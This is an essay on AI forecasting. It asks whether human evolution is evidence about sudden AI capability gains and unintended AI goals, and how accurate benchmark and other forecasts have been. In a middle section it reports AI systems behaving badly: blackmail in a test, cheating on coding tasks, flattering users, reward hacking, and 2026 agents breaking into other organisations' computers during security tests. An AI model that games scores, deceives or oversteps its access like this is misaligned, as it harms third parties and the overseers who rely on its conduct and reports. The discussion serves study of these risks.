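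AI developers have no comparable store of discarded learning to draw on. They put most of their computing power into training one large network, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and making one small change to the design. Researchers have tried methods with a slow outer loop and a fast inner one. In one of these, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer, but later researchers got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner loop. New models do start from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old computation would not help much.

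Pope therefore proposed that if we understand what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, forecasters of AI progress should stop referring to evolution altogether, even as an illustration. He compared evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so its record is no evidence about other manufacturers' cars.

He still allowed for fast progress by other means. AI systems might speed up AI research or collect their own new training data much faster than human scientists could. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and easier to study on existing systems. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, mostly because of AI, fits the first of these. That doubling matters a great deal for forecasts, though it is far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

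### How much do we know about the cause?

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which brought it more scrutiny. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to its standard of evidence. If one understood mechanism that doesn't apply to AI is enough to dismiss a past case, he argued, forecasters would have to throw out most reference classes, and Pope does not apply the standard that widely. Mowshowitz also argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had devoted themselves to having as many descendants as possible, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI. He concluded that the actual history must be at least weak evidence for the opposite view.

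Some arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that minds in general tend to gain abilities suddenly. She thinks a jump like the human one was 90% likely if they do, and 60% likely if they don't, because culture might have caused it anyway. Knowing that the jump happened should raise her 30% to

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.39

If she becomes certain that culture would have produced the jump equally often in both cases, the 0.60 becomes 0.90 and her estimate stays at 30%. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence for anyone unsure what caused the jump, but Pope is also right that understanding the cause can weaken or remove that evidence, depending on how well we understand it.

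Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought we poorly understand why humans gained so much more than other animals from passing on information without genes. Many animals do this too. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey perform it, which could support a great deal of learning by imitation. Kulveit asked why apes, if they could already copy each other, would not have gained such a large benefit from it.

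He suggested that the important event might have been culture itself, which acts as a second evolutionary process. Ideas spread, vary and compete across many brains much faster than genes do, and through this process people discovered fire, language and trade. He illustrated how such a process might start suddenly by imagining a world in which anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. People there could be fully able to pass on knowledge and still gain nothing from it until somebody finds the string. We can't tell from present-day human traits which story is true, because thousands of generations of living with culture have since changed human genes.

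A reader defended Pope by arguing that monkeys and beavers don't improve what they pass on. A dam helps the next generation, but later beavers don't improve on its design. The defense partly succeeds, since lasting improvement may have been what animals lacked. But it doesn't explain why improvements began to accumulate when they did, and a forecaster needs to know that to rule out a similar start in AI.

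Kulveit also pointed out that a model forgets what a user has taught it when a new conversation starts. This resembles the loss that Pope says AI training avoids. Training preserves what the developers put in, but most of what millions of copies could learn from their work disappears, so Pope's claim that AI has no such bottleneck is too strong. Developers who found a reliable way to pool what the copies learn might get a burst of progress. It would probably be much smaller than the human one, because companies use nowhere near a billion times as much computing power to run models as to train them.

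### Reproduction and ice cream

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that developers cannot rely on getting the goals they train for. This argument doesn't depend on how quickly humans became capable. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented ice cream. Someone who knew only that evolution selects for reproduction could hardly have predicted this, or the peacock's tail. Yudkowsky and Soares think the preferences that emerge from AI training will be just as hard to predict, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They believe that a system with such preferences and more power than humanity would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

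Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution and AI training control behaviour in very different ways. Natural selection can change only genes, which hold none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train deep learning models, adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. Cotra puts the genome at 750 million bytes and the brain at up to 10^15 connections, which could leave evolution with less than one byte for every million connections.

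Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but the difference they describe is real. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison than evolution because, like training, it acts directly on the connections that produce behaviour. They say you do get what you train for, in the sense that a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

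Pope had also argued that human evolution is not an example of what safety researchers mostly worry about, which is a single trained network that behaves well during training and badly afterwards. Brains learn throughout life, so a child growing up near an ice cream shop is a new learner in a new environment. This differs from the common description of humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world, where it misbehaved.

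Direct control over parameters makes training much more precise than evolution, but it does not remove the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Training could adjust every parameter in Marcus's number-copying network, yet the network still learned the wrong rule because that rule fitted every example. Likewise, if being honest and satisfying whoever checks its work always went together during training, a large model could learn to satisfy the checker when its developers wanted it to be honest. Developers influence the parameters only indirectly, by choosing the examples and rewards that gradient descent uses to adjust them.

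Upbringing isn't wholly reassuring either. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, and merchants who had grown up with that teaching used their knowledge of it to devise contracts that disguised the interest. Still, most people raised to be honest turn out mostly honest, so the comparison suggests a far lower chance of disaster than the book's title implies.

Mowshowitz was not reassured by Pope's point about new learners, because if goals depend on the details of each system's training, developers who keep changing their methods and data will keep producing goals they haven't tested. In Kulveit's view, evolution kept the behaviour of nearly every other species closely tied to reproduction, and only humans drifted far from it. An optimist can conclude from this that such divergence is rare, but a pessimist can reply that it appeared in the one species capable enough to remake its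 surroundings.

### Alien motives, human motives and the incidents of 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory with cases in which AI systems behaved badly. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, Grok praised Hitler, and ChatGPT flattered its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human. They think it therefore supports a different theory, that AI picks up human drives from human writing. They also think such behaviour is rare.

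That answer is a better response to the claim that AI would be alien than to the claim that it would be dangerous. A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues remarked that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a disaster. They suggest that anyone willing to create superintelligent people should also accept AI that is morally similar to people, but many people would reject both.

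Barnett and colleagues' stronger argument is that millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never anticipated, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare that reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. Nobody can rule it out, they argue, but it isn't reasonable to believe without some specific sign.

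Specific signs of a lesser danger have since appeared. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Neither company had intended this. METR investigated the best-known case and concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Barnett and colleagues could say that this fits their view. They had named reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its developers didn't want, as one of the most plausible risks. The agents were pursuing a high score, and there was no sign that they aimed to harm humanity. The companies then found the problem and added safeguards, which is the trial and correction that Barnett and colleagues expect to keep AI safe. However, they had also cited the growing controllability of models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence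 that this process works, and the break-ins make it much harder to argue that more capable models are simply becoming safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares could read the same events as an early, mild form of what they predict. Training rewarded the agents for completing tasks, and the agents pursued something related to that reward in ways nobody had asked for. With more ability, they might do so where people couldn't stop them. But the incidents don't fit Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would not act at all, because it would not want to get caught. These agents acted, and people caught them. If obedience means that an AI is biding its time and disobedience means that its goals are wrong, no observation could count against the theory.

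So the break-ins are evidence against the claim that current systems show little sign of danger, but only weak evidence for the forecast of extinction. Three observations would separate the two views better. The first is whether such incidents become rarer, per task attempted, as models grow more capable and developers work harder to prevent them. The second is whether agents break rules only when a score is at stake, or also to get things that training never rewarded. The third is whether a correction made after one kind of incident prevents other kinds too. Frequent rule-breaking for purposes unconnected with any reward would weaken the case made by Barnett and colleagues. A steep fall in every kind of incident, among agents with more freedom than before, would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, provided they had agreed in advance to treat it as such.

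### Is Yudkowsky consistent?

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's biological anchors because he thought brains and computers use computation too differently to estimate one's requirements from the other's. He had held this view years earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he strongly disagreed with a chart predicting that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's power. Yet he uses the evolution of the brain to predict how AI will develop and what goals it will have. To his critics, he seems to accept biological evidence only when it supports his conclusions.

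He can defend part of the combination. The brain anchors depend on applying a number estimated for brains to computers, while his argument about apes depends only on whether something that was possible in evolution is also possible in AI. If natural selection once produced a large gain in general ability from a small genetic change, then small changes can have such effects, however much computing hardware it takes to match a brain. Similarly, someone can conclude from watching birds that heavier-than-air flight is possible and still refuse to estimate an aeroplane's fuel consumption from how much birds eat.

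But evidence that something is possible doesn't establish how likely it is. Birds showed that flight was possible, but not when engineers would build an aeroplane or whether its wings would flap. Yudkowsky was fairly careful about this in 2021, when he allowed that AI might follow a smoother path than evolution did. The book's claim that AI goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours is much stronger. To derive it from evolution, he would have to show that gradient descent and natural selection are alike in the relevant way, which is what he says Cotra failed to show about brains and computers.

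His critics have a similar problem. Mowshowitz noticed that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AI when they suggest a good outcome. Pope's reason is that learning during a human life works more like AI training than evolution does, but he calls this a very low bar and doesn't consider human learning especially informative either.

In the same 2013 work, Yudkowsky borrowed a standard from the economist Robert Lucas, who had pointed out in 1976 that a measured relationship between inflation and unemployment changed once the government changed its policy. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists needed to know the underlying causes and which of them would stay the same. Yudkowsky applied this standard to a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson treated the rise of humans as one of four great accelerations in history, along with animal brains, farming and industry,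 and inferred from their timing that the next one might make the economy double every week to month. Yudkowsky thought that trends measured in a world of human minds could not hold once minds themselves improved. The same standard applies to his own comparison with evolution.

### When a mechanism carries over

A forecaster can test any comparison from another field against this requirement by naming the mechanism that produced the original result, checking whether AI training has it, and stating what people would observe if the mechanism were absent. The work of Shai and colleagues on small networks passes this test easily, because training rewards good prediction and the comparison would have failed if the expected fractal had not appeared.

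The arguments from evolution fare less well, and they differ from one another:

| Inference about AI | Mechanism in humans | Is it present in AI? | What people would see if it were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gains when learning is pooled | Culture preserved what individuals had learned | Partly, because models lose most of what they learn in use | Models that keep learning on the job improve no faster than before |
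| Sudden gains from a small change in design | A few genetic changes made apes far more general | Unknown | Each new design improves some skills and leaves most of them on trend |
| Unintended goals because control is too coarse | Genes specify little of what a brain learns | Mostly not, because training adjusts every parameter | Closer control of training makes behaviour in new situations easy to predict |
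| Unintended goals because several motives fit the training | Sweetness and nourishment used to go together | Yes, at least in small networks | Models do as intended when reward and instructions conflict for the first time |

Researchers can already check the last row. They could train copies of a model on tasks where following instructions always earns the highest score, then give them tasks where breaking an instruction would earn more. If the copies still followed their instructions, and more capable models did too, the comparison with ice cream would be much weaker. The experiment would only work if the models couldn't detect that it was a test, which will get harder to ensure as they improve.

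The second row is the hardest to check, since nobody knows what changed in the ape brain. Progress in 2024 is a partial example. The first reasoning models made a leap on Chollet's puzzles, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but METR's time horizons grew faster from about then, without a single leap. A forecaster who can't identify the mechanism should raise her estimate by a few points based on the human case, as in the step from 30% to 39%, and base any further increase on evidence from AI systems themselves.

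## Which kinds of forecast have been more accurate

A forecaster who raises her estimate by a few points based on human evolution is adding weak evidence to stronger evidence. Whether this improves her forecast depends on how large the errors of each source are and whether those errors are correlated. There are statistical rules for combining the sources, but to apply them she needs to know how accurate each kind of forecast has been.

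### When averaging helps

Suppose n forecasters each estimate the year in which advanced AI will arrive. Their errors are equally large on average, with variance s², which is the average of the squared errors. Any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If the forecasters average their answers, the variance of the result is

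s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Five people who extrapolate from the same benchmarks will make similar mistakes, so averaging their forecasts helps little. If each person's error has variance s² and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.8, the error of the average forecast has variance 0.84s². If the five work from different evidence and the correlation is 0.2, the variance is 0.36s². Adding people can't make up for similarity, because with a correlation of r the variance never falls below rs². Two forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 reach 0.6s², which is lower than a thousand forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 can reach.

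This arithmetic favours drawing on many fields, but it assumes that all the sources are equally good. Suppose instead that a forecaster's trend line has a typical error of 5 years, and that an unrelated historical analogy has a typical error of 15 years, or nine times the variance. If she averages them equally, the variance is (1 + 9) / 4 = 2.5 times that of the trend alone, and her typical error grows to 7.9 years. If she gives the trend 90% of the weight, the variance is

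0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9

times that of the trend alone, and her typical error is 4.7 years. No other weights do better. So the analogy can improve her forecast by about three months at best, and it makes the forecast worse if she gives it more than 20% of the weight.

Averaging forecasts does not remove an error that they all share. If every forecaster names a date five years too late, the average is also five years too late. Fields with opposite biases can cancel each other's errors, but a forecaster rarely knows beforehand which way each field is biased.

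A contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional human forecasters illustrates how much the quality of sources matters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

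Jacob Steinhardt, who gives current machine learning just over a third of the weight in his own forecasts, began collecting AI forecasts in August 2021. He paid generalist forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would achieve on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first predictions with the results.

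| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the network) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far outside the range the forecasters considered likely. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by 2026. A model reached that score in 2022.

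However, the size of the miss on MATH depends on a coincidence, because researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. When benchmark scores jump this much, the result on a single date is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill.

Extrapolation would hardly have helped, because too few models had been tested on MATH to form a trend. One of Steinhardt's readers suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly the same increase as later occurred on MATH. The reader thought that even a score of 80% on MATH should have been given more than a 5% chance, but admitted to saying so only after the result.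 Still, anyone in 2021 could have taken an outside view using only deep learning, by collecting dozens of such histories, and given a much wider range.

Steinhardt entered the next round himself and reviewed it in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result of 69.6% and the MMLU result both fell near the middle of the ranges he had predicted. He had looked at overall trends, listed specific improvements researchers might make, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data.

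He ranked the public forecasts on Metaculus about level with his own, followed by AI specialists from a separate tournament, that tournament's generalists, and then Hypermind. He based this ranking on only two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to compare its participants' forecasts with what Metaculus users expected for 2024.

Knowledge of recent research explains part of this ranking. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would give 74.2%. The tournament's generalists initially put the chance of MATH scores passing 55% by 2024 at 5%, because they had missed the 50.3% result published that summer. Both groups needed to read more about deep learning, but we can't tell from these cases whether they should have read less about other fields.

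### Generalists and specialists

That tournament gives a more direct comparison. From June to October 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in one of these subjects. Others were superforecasters, meaning generalists with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and world events.

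Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to do. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
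| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On average the specialists gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability. If the four questions were independent, the specialists' combined probability would be about 65 times higher. But similar language models produced all four results, so a forecaster who underestimated language models would have missed them all. The formula for averages can be turned round to estimate how many independent observations a set of n related ones is worth:

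n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four questions with a correlation of 0.8 between them provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent questions. That is far too few to establish that specialists forecast AI better in general.

The tournament's questions on climate technology suggest another explanation: specialists may simply have been more optimistic about their own subjects, and did well on AI because AI happened to move fast. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate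 about climate technology.

Counting all subjects together, the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that had come due. Members of either group typically did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The Institute's summary does not score the rules separately on AI questions, so readers can't tell from it whether the rules also beat the forecasters there.

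### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Late in 2025 it asked the panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. The miss was smaller than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

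In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, using METR's measure of how long tasks take humans. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' median implied that time horizons would double about every 216 days, which is slower than any trend METR had fitted to its 50% horizons. Almost any extrapolation would therefore have improved their forecast in this case.

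Superforecasters were a little more optimistic than experts this time, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. If they prove right, they will have been more accurate than the experts, reversing the ranking from the 2022 tournament.

People who follow AI closely did better in another survey. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest website asked 421 of its readers and social media followers to predict AI scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

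| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
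| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of benchmark scores were much more accurate than those from 2021 and 2022. The forecasters had more data, and most of them already expected fast progress. On Cybench, their forecasts were 20 points too low. Judging by their explanations, Epoch AI suggests that many hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and had relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard.

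The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The more optimistic forecasters expected revenue to triple, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. But the same forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as much as pollsters found.

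In the survey, people who expected advanced AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, so the results are little help in choosing between early and late dates. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that the scores measure progress towards replacing human workers.

### AI 2027 and other fast forecasts

*AI 2027*, the scenario in which language models soon take over AI research, erred in the opposite direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario expected to take a year would take about 18 months. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%, which would make it 16 months. Most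 of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The scenario's writers graded it themselves, and the grade depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gives between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the writers consider this a worse indicator. On all of these measures, the scenario was off by a few months for each year it predicted. The expert panel's median forecast for the programming benchmark was off by about five years.

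The authors then moved their dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Newer measurements persuaded him that time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut moves the date about six months earlier. Even a forecast built around METR's trend can therefore depend heavily on a personal judgement.

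In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had been the most pessimistic. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd says a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. But a prediction that comes true after 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as promised, which is more than "slightly" off.

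Company leaders see new models before anyone else, an advantage that outsiders cannot get by copying their method. One participant in the 2022 tournament said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

Extrapolating from trends also gave forecasts that were too cautious. In March 2025, Todd published figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026, and AI exceeded them. Bio Anchors used a rate of algorithmic progress that was much too slow, and this was the part of it closest to a deep learning trend. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons was above the long-run trend but still looked too low by March. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought she had been wrong, though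 on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

People who followed deep learning closely have mostly forecast benchmarks more accurately than generalists. On the tournament's AI questions, they gave the actual outcomes two and a half times the probability that generalists did. But nobody assigned the forecasters a method, and both specialists and superforecasters use judgement and extrapolate trends. Some of the difference came from reading recent papers and some probably came from optimism, and the scores don't show how much came from the method.

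### Evidence from outside AI

Researchers have tested methods more directly in other subjects, where they could compare hundreds or thousands of forecasts.

In 2007 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong published experiments in which they gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and asked which of several decisions the parties had made. Experts who used their judgement alone were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Others followed a procedure called structured analogies, in which they listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and noted how each had ended. The researchers used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast, and these forecasts were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% for experts who had thought of at least two analogies and had personal experience of the closest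 one.

This supports using analogies carefully, as forecasters do when they state the assumption behind a comparison with electrification. But pay disputes happen every year, so an expert may have experienced several, whereas nobody has experienced a technology that does most intellectual work. Green and Armstrong also compared analogies only with unaided judgement, so their results can't show that analogies forecast better than measured trends.

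In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, were more accurate than hedgehogs, who explained most events through one big idea. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialism, where they knew enough to explain away anything that didn't fit their idea.

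Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") forecast better than those who relied on one big theory ("hedgehogs"). This is often quoted in favour of broad evidence, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone with a single theory of AI. But Tetlock also tested simple rules that extended each country's recent record, and they beat the foxes. The best people could predict about 20% of the variation in outcomes, crude extrapolation 25 to 30%, and formal statistical models nearly half. Someone who extrapolates benchmark scores also isn't necessarily a hedgehog, and a historian who thinks every technology takes 40 years to matter is at least as much of one.

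Generalists can still be very good at forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmark results are therefore more surprising than poor forecasts from the general public would be. One likely reason they did poorly is that they are used to forecasting politics, where expecting little change is usually a good strategy.

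Simple statistical models are hard to beat by much when there is plenty of data. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than a basic statistical model's for sports results, and 6% smaller for films' box office receipts. The essay argues that this understates the markets' achievement, because leagues try to make matches unpredictable. Even so, the sports model came close to the markets using only a team's record and whether it was playing at home.

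### How well technology trends continue

In 2016 the complexity researchers J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested extrapolation on the costs of more than 50 technologies. They pretended to stand at each past date, extended the trend up to that point, and compared it with what followed. They treated a technology's cost as changing at a steady average rate with random yearly shocks that never wear off. In the simplest version, someone who has m years of data and looks t years ahead has a forecast error with variance

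K²(t + t²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, and the other from having estimated the rate of change with limited data. With five years of data, the variance is 1.2K² for a forecast one year ahead and 30K² for ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large. With some allowance for shocks in neighbouring years being related, this fitted the errors they found well.

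Many extrapolated AI trends are less than five years old. The formula suggests that such extrapolations can be trusted for a year or two and need very wide ranges beyond that. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula leaves out permanent changes in the rate. METR's fits to shorter and longer periods, for example, give different rates, which may reflect such a change.

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched three decades of research on extending technology trends and kept 25 of 5,498 search results. They observe that there is no generally accepted best method and that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) graded past technology forecasts and found that quantitative methods beat expert opinion on average, although more of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. They concluded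 that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

That division fits AI quite well. Forecasters can use a benchmark trend to date the next few doublings, but they still have to judge whether what the benchmark measures will lead to advanced AI at all.

### Would the same forecasters win again?

Most AI forecasts that have come due predicted benchmark scores one to three years ahead. These conditions are close to the best for extrapolation, because forecasters have a number to extend and developers deliberately try to raise it. Far fewer forecasts about ordinary work have been scored. Naam credits AI 2027 with some remarkably accurate predictions, but argues that its original scenario greatly overestimated how long AI could work unaided on real research. A forecaster's good record on programming tests is therefore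 only weak evidence that her employment forecasts will be accurate.

The period also favoured anyone who expected fast progress. Spending on AI grew extremely quickly, and the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, or roughly 170-fold over four years. A forecaster who assumed by habit that AI would speed up would have looked skilful.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared two rules for forecasting costs, using data on 62 technologies. Under a general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The two rules were almost equally accurate because production had usually grown at a steady rate, so each doubling took about the same time. They give different forecasts when growth slows. If progress in AI depends on time, it will continue when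 companies stop multiplying their spending, but if it depends on how much computing power they have used, it will slow down. The forecasts scored so far can't show which rule applies to AI, because spending never stopped growing.

So far, a good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Long-term forecasts can't be scored yet, but they have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys taken a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

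More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

Many published records don't allow even this kind of comparison. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A success rate of 48% could be excellent or poor, depending on how bold the predictions were. To tell which, readers would need a probability for each prediction or another forecaster's answers to the same questions.

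AI forecasting programs may let researchers test which kinds of evidence produce better forecasts. According to the Hindustan Times article, the programs' owners can give them only the information available at some past date, then see how different information would have changed the forecast. Researchers could ask one program several hundred questions about AI, giving it only deep learning data in one run and adding economics and the history of technology in another. They would need a model trained before the events in question, because a later model's training data might contain the answers. They would also need to include questions about jobs, revenue and regulation, since a test made up only of benchmark scores would favour deep learning data.
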